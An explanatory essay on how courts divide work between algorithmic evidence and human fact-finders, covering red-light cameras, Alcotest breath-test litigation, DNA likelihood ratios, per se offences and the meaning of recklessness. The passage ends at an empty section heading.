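# Human judgment in legal decisions that rely on algorithmic evidence

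## The proposed division of work between machines and human fact-finders

Algorithmic evidence is the output of a device or program offered as proof in a legal proceeding. Police and prosecutors have long relied on breath-alcohol testers and radar guns. They now also use data from consumer products, especially cars, and software that interprets mixed DNA samples. In *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Gless, Lederer and Weigend expect data from consumer products to become more important. As algorithmic evidence spreads, courts and legislatures have to settle how much of a case it may decide. One proposal is to let machines establish the facts while people judge blame. A device may establish how fast a car was going, for example, but a human being must decide whether the driving was reckless, or wanton (extremely indifferent to the safety of others).

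In a hypothetical case, a car hits and kills a pedestrian on a crossing in a 40 mph zone. The traffic signal's log shows that the driver's light had been red for 3.2 seconds when the car passed it. The car's event data recorder, which stores driving data from the last seconds before a crash, shows a speed of 68 mph and no braking. Prosecutors charge the driver with a homicide offense that requires recklessness, which roughly means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk.

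Each of these readings is an automated assertion, a claim that a machine conveys and a party offers as true. If the readings are accurate, they establish a good deal about the car, but they do not show whether the driver saw the light, why the car never slowed, or whether the driver was reckless.

### Who finds the facts

The fact-finder is the person or body that decides what happened and whether the conduct meets the legal test for liability. In an American criminal jury trial, the judge explains the law and the jurors decide both questions. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a case about false statements on federal housing loan forms. Conviction required the statements to be "material", meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision. The trial judge told the jurors that the statements were material and that this was not for them to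 decide. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this violated the Constitution, because a defendant is entitled to have the jury decide every element of the crime, including any that requires applying a legal standard to the facts. Jurors normally give a general verdict of guilty or not guilty, without separately answering factual questions such as what colour a signal was.

In a trial without a jury, the judge performs both tasks. Some legal systems also let a prosecutor perform them. In *Robot Testimony?*, Silverman, Arnold and Gless write mainly about Switzerland and Germany. They count both trial judges and prosecutors who close cases by summary penalty order as fact-finders. A penalty imposed this way stands unless the accused asks for the ordinary procedure.

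Administrative officials also find facts. An official who suspends the driver's licence after the collision would have to decide what happened and then apply a licensing rule to it, usually subject to court review. These decisions can mix fact and law as much as any a jury faces. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, recounts the case of Joe Knudsen, a labourer who injured his leg while splicing a cable on a barge in Alabama in 1927. A federal compensation law covered maritime workers, but the barge's owner had fired Knudsen shortly before the injury, so the main question was whether he was still an employee when it happened. A film of the whole day would have shown what he did on the barge, but not whether the law should count him as employed.

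### Historical fact and evaluative judgment

Such a film could show what lawyers call historical fact, meaning what happened, described without judging it. The Supreme Court's 1963 definition in *Townsend v. Sain*, which a federal appeals court later quoted in *Imbler v. State of California*, covers external events and "the credibility of their narrators". An evaluative judgment, by contrast, applies a standard of conduct to the facts. *Gaudin* involved both. What the defendant stated and what decision the agency was trying to make were matters of purely historical fact. Whether the statement was material to that decision was a "mixed question of law and fact", a kind of question the Court observed that juries had typically answered.

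In the collision, the colour of the light, the speed and the absence of braking are historical facts. Whether the driver drove recklessly is an evaluative judgment, but it depends partly on what the driver was aware of, which is also a historical fact.

Courts developed this distinction to divide work among human beings. It helps to separate the tasks of judge and jury, and in *Imbler* it determined how far a federal court had to accept a state court's findings. In *Gaudin*, the government tried to use it to shrink the jury's role, arguing that jurors need decide only the factual components of an element and that the judge could apply the standard. By contrast, the more recent proposal about machines would let jurors apply the standard but no longer have them decide some of the facts.

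### What the machines supply

How safe it would be to stop leaving a fact to jurors depends on the kind of data that establishes it. Silverman and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The first is raw data, the first digital representation of something physical, such as whether a system is on or off, or how fast a wheel is turning. A person could in principle check it, for instance with a stopwatch. The second is measurement data, which an algorithm produces from raw data in steps that an expert can retrace. For example, a car computes its speed by averaging the readings from sensors at its four wheels. They admit that the line between the two is not always clear, because even raw data needs some processing before anyone can read it.

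Evaluative data is a system's own assessment of a situation, produced by a process that no human can completely reconstruct. One example is a drowsiness alert. The system monitors signs such as steering movements, posture, breathing and eyelid position, compares them with its training data, and issues an alert when they pass a threshold. It records the alert but not every measurement behind it. A driver whose eyelids droop naturally might therefore trigger an alert while fully rested and have little way to prove it. Car makers also design these systems for safety, whereas breath testers and radar guns are built to produce evidence, and no common forensic standard governs how a drowsiness system distinguishes fatigue from awkward posture.

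The problem has already come up in practice. In 2016 the Swiss press reported a crash in which a sports car seriously injured a motor scooter rider. The driver denied consciously noticing that he was tired. Prosecutors replied that he should have known, because the car's driving assistants had issued several alerts during the journey. He accepted a summary penalty order some weeks later, so the alerts were never tested at trial.

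Under this classification, the state of the signal lamp in the hypothetical collision is raw data, and the state of the brake probably is too. The 68 mph figure is measurement data. The collision involves no evaluative data, so it is a favourable case for anyone who wants machines to settle the facts.

Risk scores estimate how likely a person is to offend again. Slobogin (2025) notes in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases* that expert opinion on that question is common at sentencing, in criminal commitment proceedings and in some pretrial detention hearings. A risk score for the driver would not be evidence of what happened at the crossing, but it might matter before trial, if a judge had to decide on detention, or after a conviction.

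### Roth's fourth principle

The American evidence scholar Andrea Roth makes the proposal most directly in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), which sets out four principles for criminal cases. Three concern safeguards in the design and testing of software, the parties' access to evidence and technology, and the defendant's right to contest machine results. The fourth is a right to fact-finding that is "epistemically competent", meaning that the fact-finder can understand the evidence, and that keeps a human in the loop, so that a person makes or approves any significant decision about the defendant's liberty.

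Under this fourth principle, Roth tentatively suggests that the law could limit jurors' power to decide historical facts, such as "was the light red?", as long as it preserves their power to decide whether the defendant drove "recklessly". She reasons that if lay jurors cannot assess what a piece of technical evidence is worth, someone or something other than the jury might decide some historical questions.

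She does not say who would answer them. It could be a judge, after hearing experts, or a specialist panel. The machine itself would be a poor choice by her own standards. The measures she lists for keeping humans involved include a ban on machine experts giving dispositive testimony on ultimate questions of fact. They also include a rule that a human expert must vouch for a machine expert's results and may be liable for injustices caused by inaccuracy. In the collision case, then, a judge would most likely instruct the jurors to treat the red light, and perhaps the speed, as established.

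American constitutional law restricts that arrangement. After *Gaudin*, no judge may withdraw an element of a crime from the jury. In a criminal prosecution for running a red light, the colour of the light would be an element. In a prosecution for reckless killing, it is one piece of evidence among several, which arguably leaves more room. But the U.S. Supreme Court also repeated that evidentiary shortcuts must not undermine the fact-finder's responsibility to find the ultimate facts beyond a reasonable doubt. Roth's right of contestation supports similar limits. She points out that even compelling algorithmic evidence cannot stop a defendant from presenting a defence. A driver who claims that the signal's clock was wrong needs someone with authority to hear the claim. Her earlier article *Machine Testimony* (2017) explains that the claim might deserve a hearing because some machine output,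 like human testimony, depends on the credibility of its source, and human or machine errors can make it false.

Roth attaches three demands to the fourth principle, and the suggestion about jurors makes little sense without them.

Roth argues that American criminal justice has become more mechanical through mandatory arrest laws, sentencing guidelines and offences defined by blood alcohol level. The more mechanical the rules, she says, the more the system needs people to act as safety valves, correcting results that are legal but unjust (equity) or showing leniency beyond what a defendant deserves (mercy). She would not let criminal liability rest on an automated decision alone. Red-light cameras come closest to this in the United States, and they lead only to a ticket in the mail. Roth would also preserve jury nullification, the jury's power to acquit against the law and the evidence. This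 softens her proposal considerably, because jurors instructed to accept that the light was red could still acquit the driver without explaining why.

Roth's second demand is that humans not defer blindly to machines. In her view, a human in the loop is useless if they merely approve the machine's output, a danger that psychologists study as automation bias. She recommends better jury instructions, such as explaining to jurors who see a photograph how lens, angle and camera placement can mislead them. She also wants courts to borrow from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with technical systems.

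Finally, Roth demands a formal procedure for the people affected to challenge dehumanising technologies, however accurate. She mentions lie detection and the penile plethysmograph, a device that measures sexual arousal, and compares them with pumping a suspect's stomach for drugs, which the Supreme Court has condemned. A jurisdiction should decide what it finds acceptable before it looks for technology.

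### Two meanings of "evaluative data"

Roth uses the term "evaluative data" inconsistently. Early in the chapter, she adopts the definition from Silverman and colleagues, who use the term for machine output that nobody can reproduce by hand. In the sentence about jurors, she applies it to the question of whether the defendant drove recklessly. Evaluative data as first defined is a kind of evidence, distinguished by its complexity, whereas a finding of recklessness is a conclusion about conduct, however simple the evidence for it.

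Evaluative data, in the technical sense, and evaluative judgment can each occur without the other. DNA software may use a very complex model to address a plain historical question, such as whether a certain person's DNA is in a sample. A jury in the collision case could reach an evaluative judgment from a lamp's status and a speed reading. If jurors kept every question that involves evaluative data, they would keep the DNA question, which is the kind Roth would take from them because of her worry about competence. Her proposal is coherent only if she wants to preserve jurors' power to make evaluative judgments.

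### Where the distinction comes from

Roth cites two articles in a footnote as having called for the same thing. Bowers (2010), in *Legal Guilt, Normative Innocence, and the Equitable Decision Not to Prosecute*, argues that the enforcement of petty crimes should depend on considerations such as relative blameworthiness, with legal guilt often peripheral, and that prosecutors have no special insight into such questions. Roberts (2017), in *Dismissals as Justice*, examines laws in nineteen American states that let trial judges dismiss a prosecution for the sake of justice. New York's law lists factors for the judge to weigh, including the harm done, the defendant's character and serious police misconduct. Other states follow the section on offences too trivial to pursue (2.12) in the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute.

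Both articles support the claim that rules need a human being who can weigh blame, but neither is mainly about dividing a jury's questions at trial. Bowers writes about whether to prosecute, and Roberts about a judge's power to stop a case. In a later article, *Upside-Down Juries*, Bowers argues that laypeople are better at equitable evaluation than at legal analysis, which fits Roth's view of what jurors are for. However, he would have laypeople use that skill at arrest, charging, bail, plea bargaining and sentencing, and keep the trial itself legalistic.

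Roth's source for the idea of a right to a competent fact-finder is a 1998 article by Scott Brewer on scientific testimony. Rule 704 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is the closest existing model for a limit on machines, since it bars expert witnesses from giving an opinion on whether a criminal defendant had the mental state (mens rea) that the offence requires. Roth cites two sources on the danger of deference to machines. Sonja Starr suggested in 2014 that actuarial tools drive sentencing decisions, and a 1982 law review comment warned that computers might overawe fact-finders. The 1982 comment is weak evidence of how jurors behave now, because it was about very different machines.

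### Whether the line holds, and who is judging

The proposal assumes that someone can separate the facts from the judgment and hand them to different decision-makers. Ouziel (2016) gives a reason to doubt this in *Beyond Law and Fact*. Courts and scholars usually place the jury's work on a continuum, from finding historical facts, through applying law to them, to deciding whether the conduct merits punishment. Ouziel argues that this leaves out a large part of what jurors do, which is to evaluate the police and prosecutors. Jurors ask both what the officers did and whether they should have done it, and in practice they often cannot separate the strength of the evidence from the competence and legitimacy of the people who gathered it. A signal log also depends on people, because someone had to retrieve it and someone had to match its clock to the car's. An order to accept that the light was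 red would limit jurors' opportunity to ask how well those people did their work.

A firm line would still leave the human's role uncertain. Suppose the jurors in the collision case must accept the red light, the 68 mph and the absence of braking, and are then told that they alone decide whether the driver was reckless. They might ask what the driver knew and whether an emergency explains the speed. Or they might feel that the machine evidence allows only one answer, and simply give that answer. The verdict form would look the same in both cases, so the law needs some other way to tell whether a person who formally decides is really judging.

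## Facts that machines measure, and offences written around them

A red-light camera is a useful test of the idea that machines can settle facts, because it records the fact in Roth's example. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court explained how one such system worked and why a trial court could rely on its output.

### From the signal to the citation

The police in Inglewood, California, operated the red-light camera, and a private company called Redflex maintained it. The camera's computer monitors the junction unattended and tracks how long the signal has been red. When a vehicle meets programmed criteria, the system takes three photographs and a 12-second video. The photographs show the vehicle at or before the limit line with the red signal in the background, the vehicle inside the junction, and the number plate. The computer prints a data bar on each photograph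 showing the date, time, place and how long the light had been red. Redflex technicians collect the files over the internet during the day, and a police officer reviews the photographs before anyone prints or mails a citation.

Carmen Goldsmith received her citation after driving straight through the junction in March 2009. According to the data bar, the light had been red for 0.27 seconds when the camera took the first photograph, and her car was approaching at 53 mph. The second photograph, taken 0.66 seconds later, showed the car in the junction with the light still red. At 53 mph a car travels about 21 feet in 0.27 seconds, so the length of the yellow light mattered. An Inglewood police investigator, the only witness, had timed the yellow at about four seconds in checks before and after the incident, and the state minimum for a 40 mph zone was 3.9 seconds. The trial court found Goldsmith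 guilty and fined her $436.

Anyone who looks at the photographs can check the colour of the light. The figure of 0.27 seconds is harder to check, because it depends on the computer registering the signal change at the right moment. The prosecution did not have to prove that figure, because the offence required only that the light was red.

Automated enforcement also involves human choices. The National Academies' *Automated Enforcement for Speeding and Red Light Running* (2012), a set of guidelines for American agencies, recommends a grace period of at least 0.1 seconds after the light changes. The agency should not issue a citation if the law defines the junction by a painted stop bar and the first image shows the car already on it. An image taken on green or yellow means that the system is faulty. The guidelines also recommend against paying suppliers entirely by the number of citations,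 because they might find ways to increase it. California bans such payments.

### Why the court admitted the photographs

Goldsmith objected that the prosecution had not authenticated the photographs and that the data bar was hearsay. Authentication requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it claims. California's Evidence Code helped the prosecution because it creates a presumption that a printout accurately represents the images or data stored in a computer. The court read this presumption narrowly, as covering errors in printing, which makes it much weaker than the presumption in English law that a computer was working properly.

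The prosecution still had to connect the photographs to this camera and this event. The investigator's account of how the system worked and the content of the photographs were enough to do so. Goldsmith's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the photographs showed Goldsmith in the junction. The court did not require a Redflex technician to testify, and it declined to set a higher standard for digital images merely because someone could in theory manipulate them.

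The court rejected the hearsay objection because the Evidence Code does not treat a machine's output as a statement. Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that what it states is true, and under the Code only a person can make a statement. "Person" includes companies and public bodies but not machines. Nobody was watching the junction and deciding to take pictures, so nobody had made a statement. The court rejected Goldsmith's claim that she had a constitutional right to confront the witness against her for the same reason, observing that a machine cannot be cross-examined.

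That reasoning fits the definition, but it leaves defendants with less protection than they would have against a human witness. Roth points out that the special reliability tests for scientific testimony in American courts apply to human experts. Machine output offered without an expert has to meet only the ordinary requirements of relevance and authentication. Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to narrow this gap. Roth considers the inability to cross-examine a machine a reason to test it more thoroughly before trial.

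Goldsmith had asked for stricter rules, arguing that traffic courts rush defendants through and that few defendants can spend thousands of dollars on experts. The court replied that traffic defendants have the same right to subpoena witnesses and documents as people charged with misdemeanours. This answer is weak in practice, because hardly anyone would pay an expert to contest a $436 fine.

However, *Goldsmith* gives little support to stopping the fact-finder from deciding what colour the light was. The court held that the trial judge could consider the photographs. It stressed that the statutory presumptions do not fix the weight of the evidence, and that the prosecution must still prove the violation beyond a reasonable doubt.

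### How often a flag is correct

A court that hears one case at a time cannot easily see how often a camera makes mistakes. Even a very accurate camera can produce a noticeable number of wrong accusations, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles cross a junction, 1% of them on red, and that the camera catches 98% of these violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other crossings. The table also shows the results if only 0.1% of vehicles cross on red.

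| | 1% cross on red | 0.1% cross on red |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings on red | 100 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 98 | 9.8 |
| Other crossings | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Wrong flags | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 91% | about 50% |

In the first case, the camera wrongly flags only one lawful crossing in a thousand, yet about one flag in eleven is wrong because lawful crossings are far more common than violations. In the second case, the camera is equally accurate, but half of its flags are wrong because violations are rarer. So if cameras deter drivers from running red lights, a larger share of the remaining flags will be mistakes.

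Human review can correct much of this, but not if the police officer who checks the photographs approves every flag. If the officer rejects nine out of ten wrong flags and keeps all the correct ones, the share of correct citations rises to about 99% in the first case and 91% in the second.

The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the camera flags anything, the odds that a crossing is on red are 1 to 99. A flag is 980 times as likely if the crossing is on red as if it is not (98% divided by 0.1%), and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the initial odds by 980 gives 980 to 99, or about 10 to 1, which is the same 91%. A city could check the ratio by having people watch video of many thousands of crossings and count the camera's mistakes.

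### Where breath tests go wrong

A breath test produces no picture that a person can check. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court examined one device, the Alcotest 7110, in unusual detail after twenty drivers in Middlesex County challenged its results.

The Alcotest measures alcohol in a breath sample in two ways. It passes infrared energy through the sample and measures how much the alcohol absorbs, and it oxidises a small part of the sample in a fuel cell and measures the electricity this produces. The device then converts the result into a blood-alcohol concentration on the assumption that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. A normal test uses two breath samples and so gives four readings. If the readings differ by more than a set tolerance, the driver gives a third sample.

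Measurement can go wrong before the calculation starts. Alcohol left in the mouth inflates the reading, so New Jersey operators must watch the driver for twenty minutes and start again if the driver swallows something or regurgitates. An account published by the State Bar of Michigan describes tests in which the device reported a result even though breath alcohol had peaked and then fallen rapidly, a pattern that suggests mouth alcohol.

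A device may also work for most people but fail some. The court found that the 2,100 to 1 ratio underestimates blood alcohol for the vast majority of drivers, but accepted that it may disadvantage a small number. Some women over sixty could not blow the required 1.5 litres of air. The device would then report an insufficient sample, which prosecutors could use as evidence that the woman had refused the test. The court lowered the minimum for women over sixty to 1.2 litres.

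A much larger failure in calibration led to the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018). To calibrate an Alcotest, a technician heats solutions of known alcohol content to about 34°C, the usual temperature of human breath. The state's procedure required the technician to check that temperature with an independent thermometer whose accuracy was traceable to the national measurement standard. Prosecutors charged a state police coordinator with skipping this step and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. The machines he had calibrated had tested 20,667 people.

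The state argued that checking the temperature with an independent thermometer was redundant because the procedure used two other probes. The court disagreed, because the manufacturer of the Alcotest had made and calibrated both probes and nobody knew how uncertain their readings were. A retired judge who heard the expert evidence for the court found that three fairly minor errors could combine to cause a miscalibration that no one would notice. The court therefore excluded all results from machines calibrated without the independent thermometer.

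Cassidy had pleaded guilty solely because of her Alcotest result and, according to Courthouse News, had spent nearly two weeks in jail. She died before the court vacated her conviction. A later New Jersey Supreme Court case concerned how drivers facing a heavier sentence for a repeat offence could challenge an earlier conviction affected by the calibrations. The law firm Dolan Zimmerman (2018) reported a similar problem in Massachusetts, where the state had found that 390 of 392 breath-testing machines had not been properly calibrated.

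### The errors in the Alcotest's code

In *Chun* the court also allowed both sides to have software companies examine the Alcotest's source code. An expert for the defendants criticised almost every aspect of the code and, Roth reports, documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect a breath-alcohol reading.

The total of 19,500 is less alarming than it sounds. Dale Peterson notes in *Code Quality in Critical Systems* (2009) that the audit used automated tools such as lint, a program that searches code for suspicious constructions, and that large programs very rarely pass such a check without warnings. A warning may point to a serious fault or to untidy code that works, so the nine errors matter more than the total.

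An expert for the manufacturer, Draeger, identified one fault that was certainly real. When a driver gives three breath samples, the program has to compare six readings and report the lowest acceptable one, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four. As a result, one of the fuel-cell readings could be overwritten. If that reading was the lowest, the device reported the next lowest.

In a hypothetical case, a driver's first sample gives readings of 0.095 and 0.096, the second gives 0.081 by infrared and 0.079 by fuel cell, and the third gives 0.082 and 0.083. The first sample falls outside the tolerance, so the correct result is 0.079. The Alcotest should truncate this to 0.07, which is below New Jersey's limit of 0.08. If the program loses the 0.079 reading, it reports 0.08 and the driver is guilty.

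The court still admitted Alcotest results. It reasoned that the error affected only the final figure, because the printout still listed all six readings correctly. It ordered the state to recalculate every result based on three samples and to put the calculation in evidence. One estimate in the opinion was that up to 5% of drivers would ordinarily need a third sample.

The other disputed features did not persuade the court that the results were unreliable:

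- Fuel cells give lower readings as they age. When the device detected this during a control test, it raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the difference between the two methods. The court accepted the adjustment, although it undercut Draeger's claim that the methods were completely independent.
- The infrared calculation gave more weight to the end of a breath. The court accepted this too, because the last air to leave comes from deepest in the lungs and best represents the alcohol in the blood.
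- Someone had disabled a function that shuts the device down after a catastrophic error. The court ordered the state to restore it, but no expert could explain how its absence would produce a false result. Most likely the device would simply stop responding.

The court regarded the remaining complaints as matters of style or theory. Roth adds that the defendants' expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had caused a false reading in the case.

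The court also relied on "black box" testing, which checks a device's output without looking at its code. The Alcotest had correctly measured solutions of known strength, which the court thought unlikely if the code were fundamentally defective. This is good evidence about ordinary tests but weaker evidence about unusual ones. Measuring a known solution would not reveal a fault that appears only when the program compares three breath samples. Reading the code has limits too, since neither independent software reviewer noticed the fuel-cell adjustment, which Draeger's own programmer disclosed.

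*Chun* gave defendants more protection than *Goldsmith* did. The New Jersey court likewise found that the machine's report did not trigger the right to confront witnesses. But it required the state to make the operator available for cross-examination and to hand over twelve documents about the machine and its maintenance. It also ordered calibration every six months and told Draeger to offer training to defence lawyers and their experts.

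Such conditions help only if the state carries them out. Midpage's *State v. Chun* (2013), a summary of later proceedings, records that defendants accused the state of not complying with the 2008 order. The state asked to keep using the old software, saying the new version would make its central database unusable. According to Dolan Zimmerman, the court again found the results reliable and admissible. These disputes remain common enough that the National District Attorneys Association's *Breath Testing for Prosecutors* (2025) covers measurement uncertainty, traceability and demands for source code.

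### A number with no true value

Technicians can check a breath tester against a known quantity, such as a solution prepared with an alcohol concentration of 0.10, but they cannot check the main result of DNA software this way.

Software that interprets a mixed DNA sample usually reports a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the DNA data if someone else contributed instead

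A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times as probable if the suspect contributed as if they did not. The odds of guilt are not necessarily a million to one, because they also depend on the other evidence, just as the value of a camera flag depended on how many drivers ran the light.

The ratio of 980 in the camera example came from error rates that people could count. For a crime-scene sample, the software has to calculate both probabilities from a model, so the ratio depends on assumptions such as how many people contributed and how likely it is that part of someone's DNA profile failed to show up. One reasonable set of assumptions might give a ratio of one million and another 100,000, and nobody could check the sample to find out which is right. The suspect either contributed to the sample or didn't, whereas the ratio expresses how strongly the data support one of those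 answers, given the model. Roth relies here on the statisticians Christopher Steele and David Balding, who explain that the ratio has no true value in the way that a laboratory solution has a true concentration.

Tests on samples with known contributors are still useful. They show how often software wrongly links someone to a sample, although ratios of 100,000 and one million would both count as correct if the person had contributed. Comparing ratios over many samples also allows a check on their size. If the model is right, the ratios for people who did not contribute average 1, so at most one such person in a million should receive a ratio of a million or more. Confirming this for very high ratios takes an enormous number of comparisons, and it still would not validate the figure in a particular case.

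Roth therefore recommends other forms of scrutiny, including stress tests, independent review of the source code, and examination of the assumptions fed into the program. The makers of STRMix, one of the two main programs in the United States, have disclosed coding errors that could make its ratios too low. Such errors could hurt an innocent person who claims that someone else left the DNA, even though they may seem harmless to defendants.

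The likelihood ratio is a problem for any plan to use machines to settle historical facts, such as whether the suspect's DNA is in the sample, because the ratio depends on modelling choices. A judge who told jurors to accept a ratio of one million would also be telling them to accept those choices.

### From "under the influence" to a fixed limit

In the examples so far, machine evidence has had to prove what existing law requires. Legislators can also change the offence to match what a machine can measure. New Jersey did this in stages with its drink-driving law, as the New Jersey Supreme Court recounts in *Chun*.

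By 1951 New Jersey prosecutors were having difficulty proving that drivers were "under the influence", so the legislature created a presumption based on blood-alcohol level. A level of 0.15% counted as evidence of intoxication, a level below 0.05% counted as evidence of sobriety, and a level in between created no presumption. This reduced the need for expert and other testimony, but the court still had to decide whether the driver was intoxicated. In 1977 the legislature lowered the upper figure to 0.10%.

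In 1983, driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.10% became an offence in itself. This is a per se offence, defined by a measured quantity rather than a judgment about conduct. A driver could no longer answer the charge by showing that the alcohol had not affected their driving. In 2003 the legislature reduced the limit to 0.08% to meet a condition for federal highway funding.

When the legislature chose the 0.10% limit in 1983, it had research indicating that almost all drivers have reduced driving ability at that level, so the limit was a reasonable substitute for a finding of impairment. Since 1992, drivers under 21 have faced a licence suspension for a level above 0.01%, which shows that they have been drinking but not that they were impaired. The stated purposes of the 1992 law were to deter young people from drinking and driving and to direct them to treatment.

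A fixed limit also makes small differences in measurement very important. Under the 2003 law, a first offender with a result of 0.09 lost their licence for three months, while one with 0.10 lost it for at least seven. Disputes therefore shift from the driver's condition to the device. In *Chun*, experts testified for four months about the Alcotest and then for ten more days about its software, and none of this testimony concerned how the twenty defendants had driven.

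Some states keep both approaches. In Massachusetts, prosecutors can rely on the fixed limit or use witnesses to prove that the driver was impaired.

### Charging the owner

Camera enforcement can also remove judgment by making it unnecessary to know who was driving. But California held the driver responsible in *Goldsmith*, so the trial court had to decide whether the defendant was the person in the photograph. She objected that it did not show her right eye and part of her forehead. The National Academies note that sun glare, a visor or a hat can hide a driver's face, and that siblings who share a car may be hard to tell apart.

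An owner-liability law requires only a photograph of the rear number plate. The registered owner receives the penalty even if someone else was driving, much as with a parking ticket. The owner need not have known about the violation, so no one has to decide whether the owner had a guilty state of mind. In return, the guidelines recommend a lower fine than for a driver and treat the violation as civil, which means the government has to prove only that it more likely than not occurred. The guidelines do not favour either system. Driver liability makes more intuitive sense and allows the state to put penalty points on a licence, while owner liability reaches a larger share of violations and raises fewer privacy concerns.

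When an offence is defined so that proving it takes no judgment, drivers' excuses have to be considered elsewhere. A police officer at the junction would see that a driver had moved into it to let an ambulance pass, or that another officer had waved the car through, but a camera may record only a car crossing on red. The National Academies therefore advise legislators to write exceptions for such cases into the law, along with exceptions for stolen vehicles and, where state law allows it, funeral processions. Drafters have to think of these excuses in advance, so someone with a good but unusual reason will depend on the official who reviews the images or hears the appeal.

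### Proxies for blame, and the case for them

Roth's earlier article *Trial by Machine* (2016) criticises the shift from jurors' complex judgments about moral blameworthiness to mechanical proxies, which she regards as oversimplified and often dramatically inaccurate. For example, someone slightly over the blood-alcohol limit who drives two streets with great care is guilty, while an exhausted driver who has drunk nothing is not guilty of that offence, even if the second driver is more dangerous. Roth also argues that machines can hide errors and subjective choices, and that mechanical rules leave less room for dignity, equity and mercy.

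Part of Roth's complaint is that the state uses machines selectively. It promotes DNA software, which typically makes match statistics more incriminating, but defends the subjective judgment of fingerprint analysts, whose claims similar software might weaken. Prosecutors attack lie detectors as unreliable when defendants offer the results at trial, yet the state routinely uses them when it seeks to revoke probation. Roth does not oppose machines as such, and proposes a system that combines human and machine strengths, which she calls "trial by cyborg".

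There is a good case for some per se offences despite these objections. They are consistent, because the same limit applies to every driver, whether or not a judge thinks the defendant seemed drunk. Drivers can also know in advance what the law forbids, although few can tell exactly when they have reached 0.08%. Enforcement may also deter violations elsewhere. The National Academies report that red-light and speed cameras have effects at surrounding locations and that more intensive programmes bring larger benefits.

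Tal Zarsky, reviewing Roth's article for Jotwell, suggests that systematic errors by a central authority may sometimes be fairer than the biases of officials who use discretion in the field. This argument is strongest for cameras, which photograph any vehicle that meets their criteria, although officials still choose where to install them. It is weaker for breath tests. In New Jersey, police arrest a driver on suspicion before the Alcotest measures anything, so even a neutral device would not remove bias from the choice of whom to stop.

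These offences are easiest to defend when the measured quantity closely tracks the harm the law aims to prevent, the penalty is modest, and the driver has a realistic way to challenge the measurement. In drink-driving laws, blood alcohol tracks the harm fairly well at a limit of 0.10% and less well at 0.01%. Owner liability carries a modest penalty, but it would be hard to justify if the penalty were prison.

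In the collision case from the previous section, the signal log and the car's recorder could provide most of the proof that the driver ran a red light and broke the speed limit. A legislature could also create a serious offence of causing death while driving more than 25 mph over the limit. The recorded speed of 68 mph in a 40 mph zone would then settle much of the case, but a conviction would no longer establish that the driver had been reckless.

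## What a finding of recklessness or wantonness contains

A recorded speed can prove an offence defined by speed. Recklessness is harder to prove because it combines a state of mind with a judgment about conduct. Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, the usual American starting point, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that an element of the offence exists or will result from his conduct. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from the way a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. To decide whether it is, the fact-finder considers the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about.

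Jurors who convict under this definition have found that a risk existed, that it was substantial, that the defendant was aware of it, that it was unjustifiable, and that ignoring it was a gross deviation from proper conduct. In a reckless homicide, the relevant risk is that someone will die. The red light and the speed help show how great that risk was, but they are not elements of the offence. A driver who ran the same light at a crossing he knew was fenced off might have broken traffic law without consciously risking anyone's life.

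The Code also requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness when the law defining an offence does not specify a mental state. Minor offences that the Code calls violations generally require no mental state.

### Knowledge, negligence and wantonness

Under the Code, a person knowingly causes a result if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. Negligence requires no awareness, only that the person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that failing to perceive it was a gross deviation from a reasonable person's care. A driver who saw a red light and drove on might be reckless, while one who missed it because he was reading a text message might be only negligent, unless he realised how dangerous it was to read while driving.

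English courts took longer to make awareness essential. In *R v Caldwell* (1981), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed a conviction for reckless damage if the risk would have been obvious to an ordinary person, even if the defendant had never thought about it. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning. The fire spread to the building and caused about £1 million of damage, a risk neither boy had recognised. The House of Lords abandoned the *Caldwell* test. According to a case summary in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the court considered it neither moral nor just to convict people, especially children, because of what someone else would have realised. A defendant is now reckless about a result if he was aware of a risk that it would occur and it was unreasonable to take that risk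 in the circumstances known to him.

| Standard | What the defendant must have been aware of | What the fact-finder must evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a result, *Model Penal Code* | That the result was practically certain | Nothing further |
| Recklessness, *Model Penal Code* | The risk | Whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and whether disregarding it was a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct |
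| Negligence, *Model Penal Code* | Nothing | Whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and whether failing to perceive it was a gross deviation from reasonable care |
| Recklessness, *R v G* | The risk, with no stated minimum size | Whether taking it was unreasonable |

Mens rea does not always involve evaluation. Jurors who decide whether a traveller knew that her suitcase contained drugs are answering a factual question, even if it is a hard one. Negligence, by contrast, is almost entirely evaluative, and the defendant may not have thought about the risk at all. A rule that reserved decisions about "mental states" for human beings would therefore cover two very different tasks.

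Wantonness has no settled place on this scale. Counsel Stack's *Illinois Statutes § 4-6* shows that Illinois defines recklessness in much the same words as the Code. Illinois law also treats a reckless act as wanton unless a particular statute clearly requires another meaning, so a finding of wantonness there usually contains the same elements as a finding of recklessness. Elsewhere the word can mean extreme indifference to other people's safety or rights. Jurors would then have to find that the driver knew about the risk and hardly cared whether anyone died, and decide whether his indifference was bad enough to count as extreme.

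### What the logs prove about the driver

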